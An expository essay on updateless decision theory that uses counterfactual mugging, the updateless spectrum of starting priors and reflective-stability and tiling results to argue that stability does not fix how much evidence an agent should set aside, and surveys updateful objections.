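# Choosing among versions of updateless decision theory: how much knowledge to set aside

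## Updateless choice and what it sets aside

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a family of proposals in decision theory, the study of how an agent with certain beliefs and goals ought to choose. Most decision theories have the agent take in all its evidence and then pick the act that looks best. An agent that follows UDT instead sets aside some of that evidence, works out which general rule of conduct looks best given its remaining beliefs, and then does what the rule prescribes for its actual situation. The idea dates from 2009 and came out of puzzles about agents whose choices others can predict. Its supporters agree that choosing this way leads to better outcomes in some of those puzzles, but they disagree about how much evidence the agent should set aside, which the basic theory does not specify.

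Two older theories form the background to updateless decision theory. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent picks the act with the best effects. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it picks the act whose performance would be the best news. The usual example of how they differ is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares analyse in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an agent can take a closed box alone or together with a second box that visibly holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. An EDT agent takes only the closed box, because doing so would be news that the million is 99% likely to be there. Its expected payoff is then $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both. A CDT agent takes both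 boxes, because the contents of the closed box are already fixed and the second box adds $1,000 whatever the chance that the million is there.

The two agents make different choices about the boxes, but both are *updateful*, meaning that they decide using their current beliefs, after taking in everything they have observed. This makes little difference in Newcomb's problem, because the agent has seen nothing that bears on the prediction by the time it chooses.

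### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case that exposes the habit. Omega, an honest being that can predict what the agent would do in situations that never arise, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is now asking for the $100. Nesov stipulates that the deal is unique and that the agent's answer will change nothing else in the world, so the agent can't be paying to protect its reputation or to benefit from a later round.

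Before the toss, being an agent who pays is worth

> 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and being an agent who refuses is worth nothing. Once the agent has seen tails, paying is worth −$100, and refusing is still worth nothing. Nobody has made a mistake in either sum. The agent's goals are the same on both sides of the toss. All that has changed is that it knows how the coin fell.

Someone who refuses can argue that the coin has landed, the $10,000 is not coming, and paying would only lose $100. Someone who pays will reply that heads was just as likely, and that an agent who refuses on tails would have got nothing on heads. They disagree about whether to judge an act by its consequences from here on or by the value of the whole pattern of behaviour to which it belongs. Nesov's calculation does not settle that disagreement, and he ended his post by asking readers whether paying for a benefit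 that exists only in the other branch counts as winning.

CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay once they have seen tails. *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025), the LessWrong reference entry, explains that both would have agreed to pay if asked early enough. The EDT agent would agree at any time before it sees the coin, provided it believes its decision is strongly correlated with Omega's prediction. The CDT agent would agree only before Omega examines it, because only then does its commitment cause the prediction. (Both verdicts assume that the agent gives no weight to the possibility that it is Omega's simulation. An agent that took this possibility seriously could have ordinary reasons to pay.) Each agent would therefore pay to bind itself in advance against a choice it expects to make later.

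The same problem can arise without Omega's strange powers. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a card game with the same structure. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob or keep it hidden. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars, and Bob's payoffs reward him for an honest estimate. If Alice draws a low card and shows it, *p* falls to zero and she loses nothing. But Bob reasons well about Alice. If she is someone who shows low cards, he knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses a full dollar whenever she draws high. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, while hiding every card leaves Bob at one half and costs her 25 cents each time. An updateful Alice who draws a low card still shows it, so she cannot keep a secret.

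### The updateless rule

The proposal that became UDT appeared a few months after Nesov's case. By the chronology in *Timeline of decision theory*, Nesov posted his on 19 March 2009, and Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) followed on 13 August. To state the rule one needs two terms. A *policy* assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The *starting prior* is the probability distribution by which the agent scores its policies, and it goes on using that distribution whatever it learns later. Write *x* for the observation the agent has in fact made, *a* for an act, π for a policy, *U* for utility, and E₀ for expectation under the starting prior. An updateful agent performs

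> the act *a* that maximizes E₀[*U* | *x*, *a*].

An updateless agent finds

> the policy π* that maximizes E₀[*U* | π], and then performs π*(*x*).

In the updateful formula the observation sits inside the expectation and changes the probabilities. In the updateless one it comes in only at the end, when the agent looks up what its policy has to offer for *x*. Applied to the mugging, the updateless agent compares "pay on tails" at $4,950 with "refuse on tails" at zero, adopts the policy of paying, sees tails, and hands over the money. (These formulas use evidential conditioning. A causal version would replace it with an intervention on the act or the policy.)

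An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. In an example from Dai's post, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball will be red, and it receives a logarithmic score. The policy with the best average score is to state the share of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red draw. An agent that picks this policy in advance and follows it gives the same answers as a Bayesian who updates after each draw. The agent sets the draws aside when choosing the policy, but its answers still depend on them because the policy does.

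In most situations, in fact, the two rules agree, and the reason is a piece of elementary probability. Suppose that what happens after each observation depends only on what the agent does after that observation. The value of a policy is then a weighted sum with one term per observation,

> E₀[*U* | π] = Σ P₀(*x*) · E₀[*U* | *x*, π(*x*)],

and the agent can maximize the sum by maximizing each term separately, which is what an updateful agent does. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses this identity in a proof about statistical decision rules: a rule that is best in advance under a given prior is also best once the data are in, except perhaps on data to which the prior gives probability zero. Counterfactual mugging breaks the supposition. The payoff on heads depends on what the policy prescribes for tails, so the heads term and the tails term no longer come apart. Whenever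 another agent responds to a prediction of what one would do in circumstances that may never arise, the same thing can happen.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent that selects policies can always imitate one that conditions on its observations, since "do what looks best given what you see" is itself a policy. The imitation does not work in reverse. Choosing by policy can therefore never have the lower expected value. But that expected value is calculated from the starting prior, and a person who already knows that the coin fell tails may well ask why that prior should still guide her choice. The argument shows what an updateless agent gains as measured by its starting prior, but it does not settle which prior to use.

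Dai's first formulation left the observation out of the calculation but still scored one output at a time, for the particular input at hand. In an example from the LessWrong entry, someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice between $10 and $20, having also simulated what the agent would choose had the coin landed the other way. If the two choices differ, the agent gets nothing. An agent that scores outputs one at a time may choose $10 because its prior leads it to expect its counterpart to do the same. Dai fixed this in 2010 with UDT 1.1, in which the agent scores whole policies and so picks $20 in both cases. In the formal statement in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011), the agent searches for the best policy without reference to any input, so it could in principle search once, remember the result, and never calculate an expected utility again.

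The idea had precursors in academic philosophy. Soares and Fallenstein mention David Gauthier's 1994 work and a similar decision procedure that Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010. The best-known later member of the family is functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares introduced in 2017. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome, given that an accurate prediction of the agent would have matched that output too. The agent does not condition on what it has seen, and an observation affects only which of the function's outputs it is choosing.

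### A separate question from cause and evidence

Updatelessness is better understood as something that can be added to either CDT or EDT than as a third alternative to them, even though UDT grew out of arguments about Newcomb's problem. *Updateless* here means following the policy that scores best under a starting prior that leaves out some or all of the agent's evidence. The agent can score policies by their effects, as in CDT, or by their value as news, as in EDT. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) claims that every updateful theory has an updateless counterpart.

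MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) give the clearest classification in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. They combine the updateful–updateless distinction with three ways of computing expected utility and apply the resulting six theories to three problems. The first is Newcomb's problem. The second is a variant in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor has put the million in one box only if she expects the agent, on seeing it full, to take only that box. The third is a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code, where each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

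| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

In the transparent boxes problem, an agent's choice depends only on whether it is updateful. All three updateful agents see the million, reason that it is theirs in any case, and take the extra $1,000. A good predictor foresees this and usually leaves the box empty, so MacDermott and colleagues put the expected winnings of a CDT or EDT agent at $11,000. The same agent would expect $990,010 if it had committed to leaving the $1,000 behind on seeing a full box. The agents divide differently in the twin dilemma, where the updateless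 CDT agent defects just as the ordinary one does. Although it sets its observations aside, it still regards its twin's policy as causally independent of its own.

In the table, updateless CDT takes one box even in the original Newcomb problem, where the agent has no observation to set aside. It does so because the agent now chooses a policy, and the policy causally affects the predictor's forecast, though the act does not. Choosing policies and setting evidence aside are therefore separate steps, and UDT needs both. An agent that compared whole policies but kept its knowledge that the coin landed tails would still value "pay on tails" at −$100.

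The same distinctions came up in a 2021 conversation between Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and several researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant. Their colleague Rob Bensinger published it as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021). Garrabrant proposed sorting theories by whether the agent thinks of itself as a physical object or as an algorithm, whether it reasons causally or evidentially, and whether it is updateful or updateless. Carlsmith restated the last question as whether to evaluate one's options with all one's information or relative to some prior. Demski called this a basic problem with UDT: "which prior? How much information should we use / not use?" He also wondered whether realistic agents have a prior at all, or only a series of partly coherent belief states.

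The participants disagreed about how serious this was. Garrabrant thought that the consensus around MIRI and LessWrong favoured updatelessness. Demski considered the matter still under debate. He said it was reasonable to think that updatelessness is doomed and that theorists must find another way to justify paying in cases like the mugging, a view he had sometimes held himself.

### Where versions of the theory part

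A variation on the mugging shows how much depends on Demski's question. A reader commenting on Nesov's post invented a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* Omega and asks for nothing. Suppose the agent will meet one of the two, No-mega with probability *q* and Omega otherwise. The policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − *q*) and refusing is worth $10,000 × *q*, so paying is better only if *q* is below about 33%.

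Suppose Omega arrives and the coin shows tails. An agent that sets nothing aside refuses to pay. An agent that sets aside the coin result, but not its knowledge of which being turned up, pays. If it sets aside that knowledge too, and the two beings were equally likely to begin with, it refuses, because refusing was worth $5,000 and paying $2,475. To *un-update* is to set aside information one already has and choose as if from beliefs formed without it. Here, un-updating further returns the agent to the choice it would have made without un-updating at all. All three agents use the same utilities and arithmetic. The last two are both updateless, so the instruction to be updateless does not determine whether to pay.

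Existing versions of UDT differ in at least four respects. An agent can set aside a lot in one respect and very little in another, so the whole family, which one may call the *updateless spectrum*, is strictly speaking a partial order and not a line.

The plainest difference between versions is how early a prior the agent starts from. It may set aside only its latest observation, everything it has learned since it began to reason, or nearly all information about the world. Some versions have the agent set aside mathematical facts as well as observed ones, so that it would pay even if Omega had used a digit of pi instead of a coin. However, Dai wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that it was not clear how to make the most obvious form of this work. Versions also differ over whether the agent may revise its prior afterwards. This matters because, as Demski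 and Garrabrant point out, UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, and a realistic agent has to be able to think of new ones. Finally, versions can differ over whether the agent returns to its earlier values as well as its earlier beliefs. Much of what people want depends on who they turned out to be, and Dai observes that UDT in its usual form avoids this problem by assuming that the agent has no such values.

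## Why reflective stability does not pick one version

An agent is *reflectively stable* if it would keep its decision procedure when given the chance to rewrite it. Researchers also call this property *tiling*, because a stable design repeats itself over time as a tile repeats across a floor. The test is appealing because a decision theory that tells its followers to switch to another is in a sense inconsistent. *Seeking Collaborators*, the description of a research project on tiling, treats stability as a severe requirement that rules out many theories which otherwise seem good. CDT and EDT fail the test, but updateless agents with wildly different starting priors pass it equally well, so it cannot settle how much evidence an agent should set aside.

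On the evening before the toss in counterfactual mugging, Omega has not yet examined the agent. An updateful agent calculates from its present beliefs, P, that paying on tails is worth $4,950 more in expectation than refusing, but it knows that it will refuse once it has seen the coin. Leaving a note won't help, because its future self will know more than it does now and will act on that knowledge. If the agent can rewrite its decision procedure, it has a reason to do so, and it should be willing to spend up to $4,950 on the rewrite.

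*Son of X* is the usual name for the agent that an agent using decision theory X would turn itself into if it could. Son of CDT and Son of EDT treat predictions already made differently, but neither keeps updating as its parent did. The parent does not have to choose every later act in advance. A comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes an agent that prefers to leave the detailed planning to its future self, which it expects to have more computing power. According to the comment, such an agent should still remove the updating, and also any indexical values. These are values that refer to the agent's own position, such as a wish that the money go to *this* copy and not to another.

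Suppose an agent already scores policies by a fixed distribution P and will follow its best policy, π*, if left alone. If someone offers to rewrite the agent, the rewritten agent's behaviour will also amount to some policy, and no policy scores higher than π* under P. The agent therefore gains nothing from the rewrite. It might be indifferent to some changes, such as one that affects only situations P rules out, but it has no motive to seek them.

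That argument works for any distribution P, whether it is the considered opinion of a well-informed adult or the first guess of a machine just switched on. It works because the agent uses the same distribution to choose its policy and to judge the proposed rewrite. An updateful agent judges the rewrite by its current beliefs but will choose its act by its later ones, and it wants to bind itself because the two can lead to different choices. Fixing any distribution removes this conflict. Reflective stability is therefore a reason for an agent not to update on what it will learn, but it does not determine how much the agent should have known when it began.

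An updateful agent that binds itself will naturally lock in the beliefs it has at that moment, so the agent it becomes (its "son") depends on when it binds itself. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* raises this as a worry about Son of EDT, which might begin modifying itself at the moment of its creation, when it knows essentially nothing. The essay also reports that updateless theorists disagree about how far back an agent's retroactive commitments should reach. Reflective stability could not settle this disagreement, because an agent whose commitments reach back ten minutes and one whose commitments reach back to its creation would each decline to become the other.

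### One coin, three stable agents

The disagreement is easy to put into numbers. Let *p* be the probability of heads in an agent's starting prior. With the usual stakes, the policy of paying on tails is worth

> $10,000 × *p* − $100 × (1 − *p*) = $10,100 × *p* − $100,

and refusing is worth nothing. Paying is better when *p* exceeds 1/101, or just under 1%. Suppose that three agents follow the same updateless rule and care about money in the same way, but fixed their priors at different points.

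| When the agent fixed its prior | *p* | Value of paying | What it does on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning anything about the coin | 0.5 | +$4,950 | pays |
| After finding the coin heavily weighted towards tails | 0.001 | −$89.90 | refuses |
| After seeing the coin land tails | 0 | −$100 | refuses |

If each of the three agents were offered a free pill that turns payers into refusers and refusers into payers, all three would decline it, so all three are stable. The pill would make the agent with even odds a refuser, at an expected cost of $4,950. It would make the other two payers, which would cost the agent that examined the coin an expected $89.90 and the agent that saw the toss $100. Yet the agents would willingly change one another. If they pooled their winnings, the agent with even odds would spend thousands of dollars to give the pill to the agent that saw the toss, which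 would spend up to $100 to avoid taking it.

On this coin, the agent with *p* = 0 behaves like an ordinary updateful agent, but the two act differently if Omega returns the next day with a fresh fair coin. The updateful agent refuses again as soon as it sees tails. The agent with *p* = 0 fixed its prior after the first toss, so it still gives heads on the second toss a probability of one half. It keeps using that figure after the coin lands, so it pays. It is an updateless agent, even though it refuses in the case philosophers use to introduce updatelessness. The familiar statement that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging therefore presupposes a starting prior in which heads is still possible.

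Different starting priors do not always lead to different behaviour. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, describe a mugging with stakes of $10 and $100 in which Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Before the real toss, Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses. In Version A, Omega decides whether to reward the agent by considering only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw. The best policy is then to estimate the bias from those tosses and pay unless the side on which Omega asks for money has a chance above 10/11. In Version B, Omega pays the reward with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, taken across all the practice results it might have seen. The best policy is then to pay regardless of the practice tosses. Demski and colleagues say that the agent acts updatefully on a piece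 of information exactly when Omega's reasoning about the other branch takes that information into account.

Suppose nine of ten practice tosses came up on the losing side, so the chance of the losing side on the next toss is 10/12, or about 83%. In Version A, an agent pays whether it fixed its prior before or after the practice, because 83% is below 10/11. In Version B, an agent that fixed its prior before the practice still pays, but one that fixed it afterwards refuses. The late agent calculates that paying costs $8.33 on average and raises the chance of a reward by only one eleventh, which is worth about $1.52, because the eleven possible counts were equally likely beforehand. When the agent fixed its prior matters in Version B because Omega's response depends on what the agent would have done had the practice gone otherwise.

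### Committing to ignore only some of the future

So far the agents have set aside either everything they learn after a certain date or nothing. There are many options in between, which Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on versions of UDT, arranges in a lattice. Suppose an agent expects to learn three things and can commit, for each, not to update on it. It then has eight possible commitments, one for each set of things it might ignore. Ignoring nothing leaves it fully updateful, and ignoring all three makes it fully updateless. One commitment is more updateful than another if the other ignores all the same things and at least one more. Ignoring only the first thing is thus more updateful than ignoring the first and second. But the updateless spectrum is only a partial order, because some commitments can't be ranked against each other. For example, ignoring only the first thing is neither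 more nor less updateful than ignoring only the second, since each agent updates on something the other ignores.

Suppose the three items are the results of fair coins that Omega will toss on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, with a separate mugging at the usual stakes attached to each. Each coin that the agent commits on Sunday to ignore adds $4,950 to its expected winnings, so ignoring all three is worth $14,850. An agent that has committed to ignore only Monday's coin knows on Monday night that it will refuse to pay if Tuesday's coin lands tails, so it has a reason to commit to ignoring that coin too. Of the eight possible commitments, all but the complete one give the agent a reason to rewrite them, because they leave some updating in place.

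The exception is information that nobody else's predictions depend on. If Wednesday's coin decided only whether it would be worth carrying an umbrella, the agent would act the same way whether it updated on the coin or followed a policy that mentioned it, so it would neither gain nor lose by extending its commitment to that coin. Partial updatelessness is unstable when the information the agent still updates on could affect how someone responds to what the agent would have done in another branch, and agents often can't tell in advance which information that will be.

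Stability favours complete updatelessness only relative to what the agent already knows, because the lattice contains just what it has yet to learn. An agent that draws up its lattice on Tuesday morning already knows how Monday's coin fell, so the lattice has two items, Tuesday's and Wednesday's results, and four commitments. The stable commitment ignores both results. If Omega then arrives late to collect on Monday's tails, this agent refuses, while an agent that made its complete commitment on Sunday pays. Stability cannot make either agent more updateless, and they act differently because they knew different things when they committed.

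The lattice is harder to use for a realistic agent. Such an agent could learn infinitely many things, so there are uncountably many sets of things it could ignore. There are only countably many programs, so most of those sets have no finite description. The agent has to commit to a program that sorts information as it arrives, without knowing how the program will treat statements the agent has never thought of. It also can't study the program thoroughly beforehand, because working out what the program would accept would itself teach the agent things. The agent could make more elaborate commitments, such as ignoring a fact with a certain probability, ignoring it unless at least three of five other statements prove true, or keeping a resource-intensive procedure for changing its mind. None of these complications gives the agent a reason to prefer one starting prior to another. If they leave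 it free to update on something that other agents' responses depend on, it may again want to rewrite itself.

### Whether updateless agents are stable at all

The argument for the stability of UDT treated a rewrite as equivalent to the policy that the rewritten agent would follow, but this assumption may not hold. If the world responds differently to an agent that rewrites itself to pay than to one that simply pays, the two may differ in value, and the agent might prefer to reach the best policy according to P by rewriting itself.

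For a long time nobody had proved that this could not happen. Demski said in August 2024 that he knew of no tiling theorem for UDT and that its stability was only a conjecture. Earlier work on tiling had mostly studied agents that act only on what they can prove. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so it is hard for such an agent to trust a successor that reasons as it does. Probabilistic reasoning avoids this particular obstacle, but researchers still had to find a positive result.

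In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden gives a case that seems to support the opposite conclusion. Alice and Bob each choose a successor, and the successors then play a prisoner's dilemma in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10. Each parent can deploy either a machine that always keeps its dollar or an updateless EDT agent that works from the parent's prior. Alice is an ordinary EDT agent. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will deploy an updateless successor, and that if both parents do, the two successors will almost certainly act alike. But she thinks her choice of successor is no evidence about what Bob will choose or what his successor will do. Nobody can observe or predict anybody else.

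If Alice deploys the updateless agent, it will send the money. It calculates that sending is worth −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4, while keeping the dollar is worth about nothing, because Bob's updateless successor, if there is one, would probably keep its dollar too. But if Alice expects Bob's updateless successor to reason as hers would, she has a 50% chance of receiving $10 whichever successor she picks. Deploying the updateless agent is then worth $4 to her and deploying the machine is worth $5, so she deploys the machine.

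Finnveden concludes that Son of EDT is not updateless EDT, at least in its most natural form. An EDT agent wants its successor to help those whose choices were correlated with the *parent's* choice, and the successor's own correlations are of no use to the parent. This conclusion assumes that nobody observes anything. If each parent's successor were visible to the other side, deploying the updateless agent would be a much better choice. Finnveden has also suggested that the problem extends to agents that are already updateless. Alice decides today whether to modify herself and tomorrow whether to send the money, and under a single prior, these decisions can be correlated with different things. An updateless Alice might then want to replace her later self even though the two share a prior.

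Demski replied that one should ask when a theory tiles, since every tiling theorem will need assumptions. The counterexample works only if an action and an earlier self-modification that forces it correlate differently with the rest of the world. He said tiling theorems have to assume that the environment is affected by which policy an agent carries out and not by how the agent computes it. Finnveden accepted that this assumption would defeat the counterexample but thought it a large one to make about real cases. A person deciding how to program an early AI system probably correlates mostly with other people, whereas a vastly more powerful descendant deciding the same thing a thousand years later would correlate mostly with minds like its own.

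### What the tiling theorems prove

*Understanding Trust* makes this assumption explicit. For any policy that includes self-modifications, Demski and colleagues define an *effective policy*, which produces the same outward behaviour without them. If the original policy has a robot rewire itself with a soldering iron, the effective policy has the robot make the same visible motions and then act as the rewired robot would have acted. They call their assumption Policy Fairness, which means that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility under the agent's prior. In this sense, it is fair to punish an agent for walking east, which it could avoid by walking elsewhere, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++ instead of Python. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), an earlier paper on agents that can alter their own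 goals, relies on a similar condition that neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs about what it will observe may depend on its self-modifications.

Given Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. Any such policy has an effective policy that involves no self-modification and is worth exactly as much, so no self-modifying policy can beat all the others. Some assumption like Policy Fairness is necessary, because an environment could otherwise punish agents for not modifying themselves.

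Demski and colleagues do not find this theorem very satisfying. An agent that settles its whole policy in one enormous calculation never has to trust a later self to work anything out, but a realistic agent does much of its thinking when a situation arises. They turn to UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, which chooses one response at a time and has to reason about its other choices without knowing what they will be. If it failed to coordinate with itself, it would have a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1. Their second theorem rules out such failures by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions must also look at least as good when considered separately. They call this assumption bold and unjustifiable, since it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

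Their third theorem comes closer to describing an agent that has a reason to trust itself. The agent knows that its later choices will follow the UDT 1.0 rule, but not what they will be. In exchange, the theorem limits each self-modification to a single response in some other situation and adds conditions on how the agent's choices fit together. It also requires that the agent not underestimate the value of its best later choice before it knows which choice that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

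A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes that last requirement. If the agent's estimate can fall short by up to some amount, its preference for any self-modification can exceed zero by at most that amount. For an agent that keeps learning, the average excess shrinks to zero if the branches of its decision problem are suitably independent or if it keeps trying every combination of choices often enough. The follow-up keeps the fairness assumption and the limit on self-modification.

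Finnveden's case violates the fairness assumption. Suppose Alice is updateless and has the same beliefs about what her present and later decisions are correlated with. Conditional on her later self choosing to keep the dollar, she expects almost nothing, because Bob's updateless successor would probably do the same. Conditional on her modifying herself today into something that keeps the dollar, she expects $5. Fairness requires these two figures to match, because the outward behaviour is the same. The theorems are therefore consistent with the counterexample, and the remaining dispute is over how often real correlations satisfy the fairness assumption. Finnveden's example about the programmer and the distant descendant is a good reason to doubt that they always do, so the unqualified claim that every updateless agent is stable is too strong.

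This weaker claim is still little help in choosing a starting prior. An agent in Alice's position wants to change whom its successor cooperates with, which gives it no general reason to move to an earlier or later prior. In counterfactual mugging, the instability need not arise. If Omega's prediction depends only on whether the agent would pay on tails, and not on whether it would do so by its ordinary procedure or because it had rewritten itself, then the agents with *p* at 0.5, 0.001 and 0 all satisfy Policy Fairness. The theorem for UDT 1.1 then shows that all three are reflectively stable, although the first pays and the other two refuse.

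Demski was still working towards a further tiling theorem when he wrote *Coherent Care*. He has since made perfecting decision theory a lower priority and now mainly models when one updateful reasoner should trust another, according to *Abram Demski*, a profile on the site of the research mentoring programme MATS. *Coherent Care* describes UDT's need for a prior as a real drawback. CDT and EDT can give advice from an agent's current beliefs (with some causal information for CDT), but UDT also needs a prior, which the decision problem does not provide. Demski lists what that prior is in real life as one of the main philosophical questions for UDT's adherents.

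## Keeping what is already known and committing only from now on

The least demanding choice of prior is what the agent believes now. The agent then has nothing to un-update, and if it has already seen the coin land tails, it keeps its $100. People who accept this disagree about how the agent should treat future evidence. Some hold that it should judge every act by its evidence at the time, so paying is a mistake whenever the coin lands tails and nothing actually forces the agent to pay. Others recommend that it make a general commitment today and keep it even when later evidence counts against doing so.

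### Good policies and right acts

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT for a philosophy journal and later published his objections as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In one of his cases, a woman has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He is extremely good at predicting who pays, though not infallible, and she knows that she will never face a similar situation again. FDT tells her to refuse, because people who refuse rarely attract blackmailers. Schwarz finds this insane, because she is already being blackmailed and cannot choose a life in which she wasn't. In the same way, an agent that has seen tails cannot choose to have seen heads.

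William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a case with higher stakes, in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one holds a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take the right box, and she would have left it out had she expected the agent to take the left. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and the agent is the last person in the universe, so it has no reputation to protect. Judged in advance, the policy of taking the left box even with a bomb in it carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of death, while the policy of taking the right box almost certainly costs $100. Unless the agent counts its death as worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars, the first policy scores higher, so FDT recommends taking the left box even to an agent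 that can see the bomb. MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent that is certain what each act will bring should choose the act that brings the most. The same principle rules out paying on tails.

MacAskill does not deny that it can be good to be the sort of agent that pays. He borrows a distinction from moral philosophy between a criterion of rightness, which is the standard an act has to meet, and a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing. In chess the standard is checkmate, but a player does better to follow rules of thumb about opening moves and the value of rooks than to think of nothing except checkmate. He proposes using CDT to assess acts, characters, rules and anything else one likes. On this *global* CDT, becoming a payer can be right on the evening before the toss, and paying can still be wrong once the coin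 shows tails. An agent that refuses may grant that it would have done better in expectation as a payer. That is a fact about what character to have, and it gives the agent no reason to hand over money now. (Demski replied that one should judge the choice by the probabilities that define the problem, which here means those from before anyone saw the bomb.)

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) applies the distinction to a benefit the agent has already received. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor wakes only those who would cut off a leg thirty years later for no further gain. By then, the agent is certain to be awake whatever it does. The disposition was worth having, but according to the essay, this does not make the amputation rational.

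DiGiovanni, the author of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, answers the charge that an updateful agent will accept bets that together lose money however the world turns out. In a case that Briggs published in 2010, scientists toss a fair coin on Sunday and put Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if it landed heads and twice if it landed tails, and she cannot tell one waking from the other. With one convenient choice of stakes, a bet on offer on Sunday wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, which makes it worth $1.50. A bet on offer at each waking loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. Suppose that Beauty, on waking, thinks tails twice as likely as heads, because tails produces twice as many wakings. As an EDT agent she also counts the $6 twice, since she will choose alike both times. The second bet is then worth

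> (1/3) × (−$19) + (2/3) × $12 ≈ $1.67.

She takes both bets and ends up $2 poorer whichever way the coin fell.

DiGiovanni denies that Beauty has made a mistake. Binding oneself is an act like any other, and if Beauty can do it on Sunday, she should bind herself to take only the first bet. If she cannot, her only decision on waking is whether to take the second bet, which she judges to be a good one. The certain loss comes from taking both bets, and she is never offered them as a pair. DiGiovanni finds a precedent in Brian Hedden's 2015 defence of time-slice rationality, the view that what a person should do depends on her present state of mind and not on her earlier or later ones.

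These arguments don't refute someone who takes it as basic that choices should be best from some earlier standpoint, as DiGiovanni acknowledges. He sees no motive for deciding from a standpoint one no longer occupies, when the world in which the coin fell the other way does not exist. The winnings of agents who pay can't settle the dispute either. *How to not do decision theory backwards* (DiGiovanni, 2026) argues that the two sides disagree about what it means to do better under uncertainty. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population, but he prefers to judge a theory by how it performs in a wide range of problems, regardless of how the agent got into them. He admits that he cannot prove his test is better. So the updateful position is coherent, but these arguments don't show that the updateless one is mistaken.

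### Paying without un-updating

An updateful agent may still pay in the mugging if it has suitable preferences. Schwarz points out that a designer can make agents resist blackmail without changing their decision theory, by giving them enough pride to prefer ruin to submission. A similar change works in the mugging. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) describes an agent that cares about the branch where the coin landed heads, perhaps because it believes that branch is as real as its own. If it follows EDT, it can treat paying as evidence that its counterpart there receives $10,000. It should then pay if it values money equally in both branches and thinks the other branch is more than 1% likely to exist. An orthodox CDT agent with the same sympathies still refuses, because its actions in one branch have no effects in the other.

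Another argument for paying relies on the agent's uncertainty about where it is. Omega has to predict what the agent would do on tails, and it might do so by simulating the agent seeing tails. For all the agent knows, it is that simulation. In that case the real coin landed heads, and agreeing to pay will cause Omega to give the real agent $10,000. Let *s* be the agent's credence that it is the simulation. If the agent would, as a simulation, care about the real agent's money, it should treat *s* as it would treat the probability of heads in an ordinary mugging.

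Paying is therefore better once *s* exceeds 1/101. If Omega runs one simulation when the coin lands heads and none when it lands tails, a natural value for *s* is one half, and paying is worth $4,950, the same value the updateless agent calculated. Even a CDT agent should pay, whether or not it ever had a chance to commit, because the simulation's answer causes the payment.

The problem is that this depends heavily on how Omega makes its predictions. A predictor need not simulate anyone. MacAskill imagines one that relies on past conduct, or on nationality if Scots tend to choose one way and the English the other. An agent that knows Omega works like this should set *s* to zero and refuse. Even when the predictor runs a simulation, the right choice depends on what the simulated agent sees. Wei Dai observed in a comment on MacAskill's essay that the bomb story does not specify whether the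 simulated agent saw a bomb. If it saw an empty box, anyone who sees a bomb knows she is not the simulation and can take the right-hand box.

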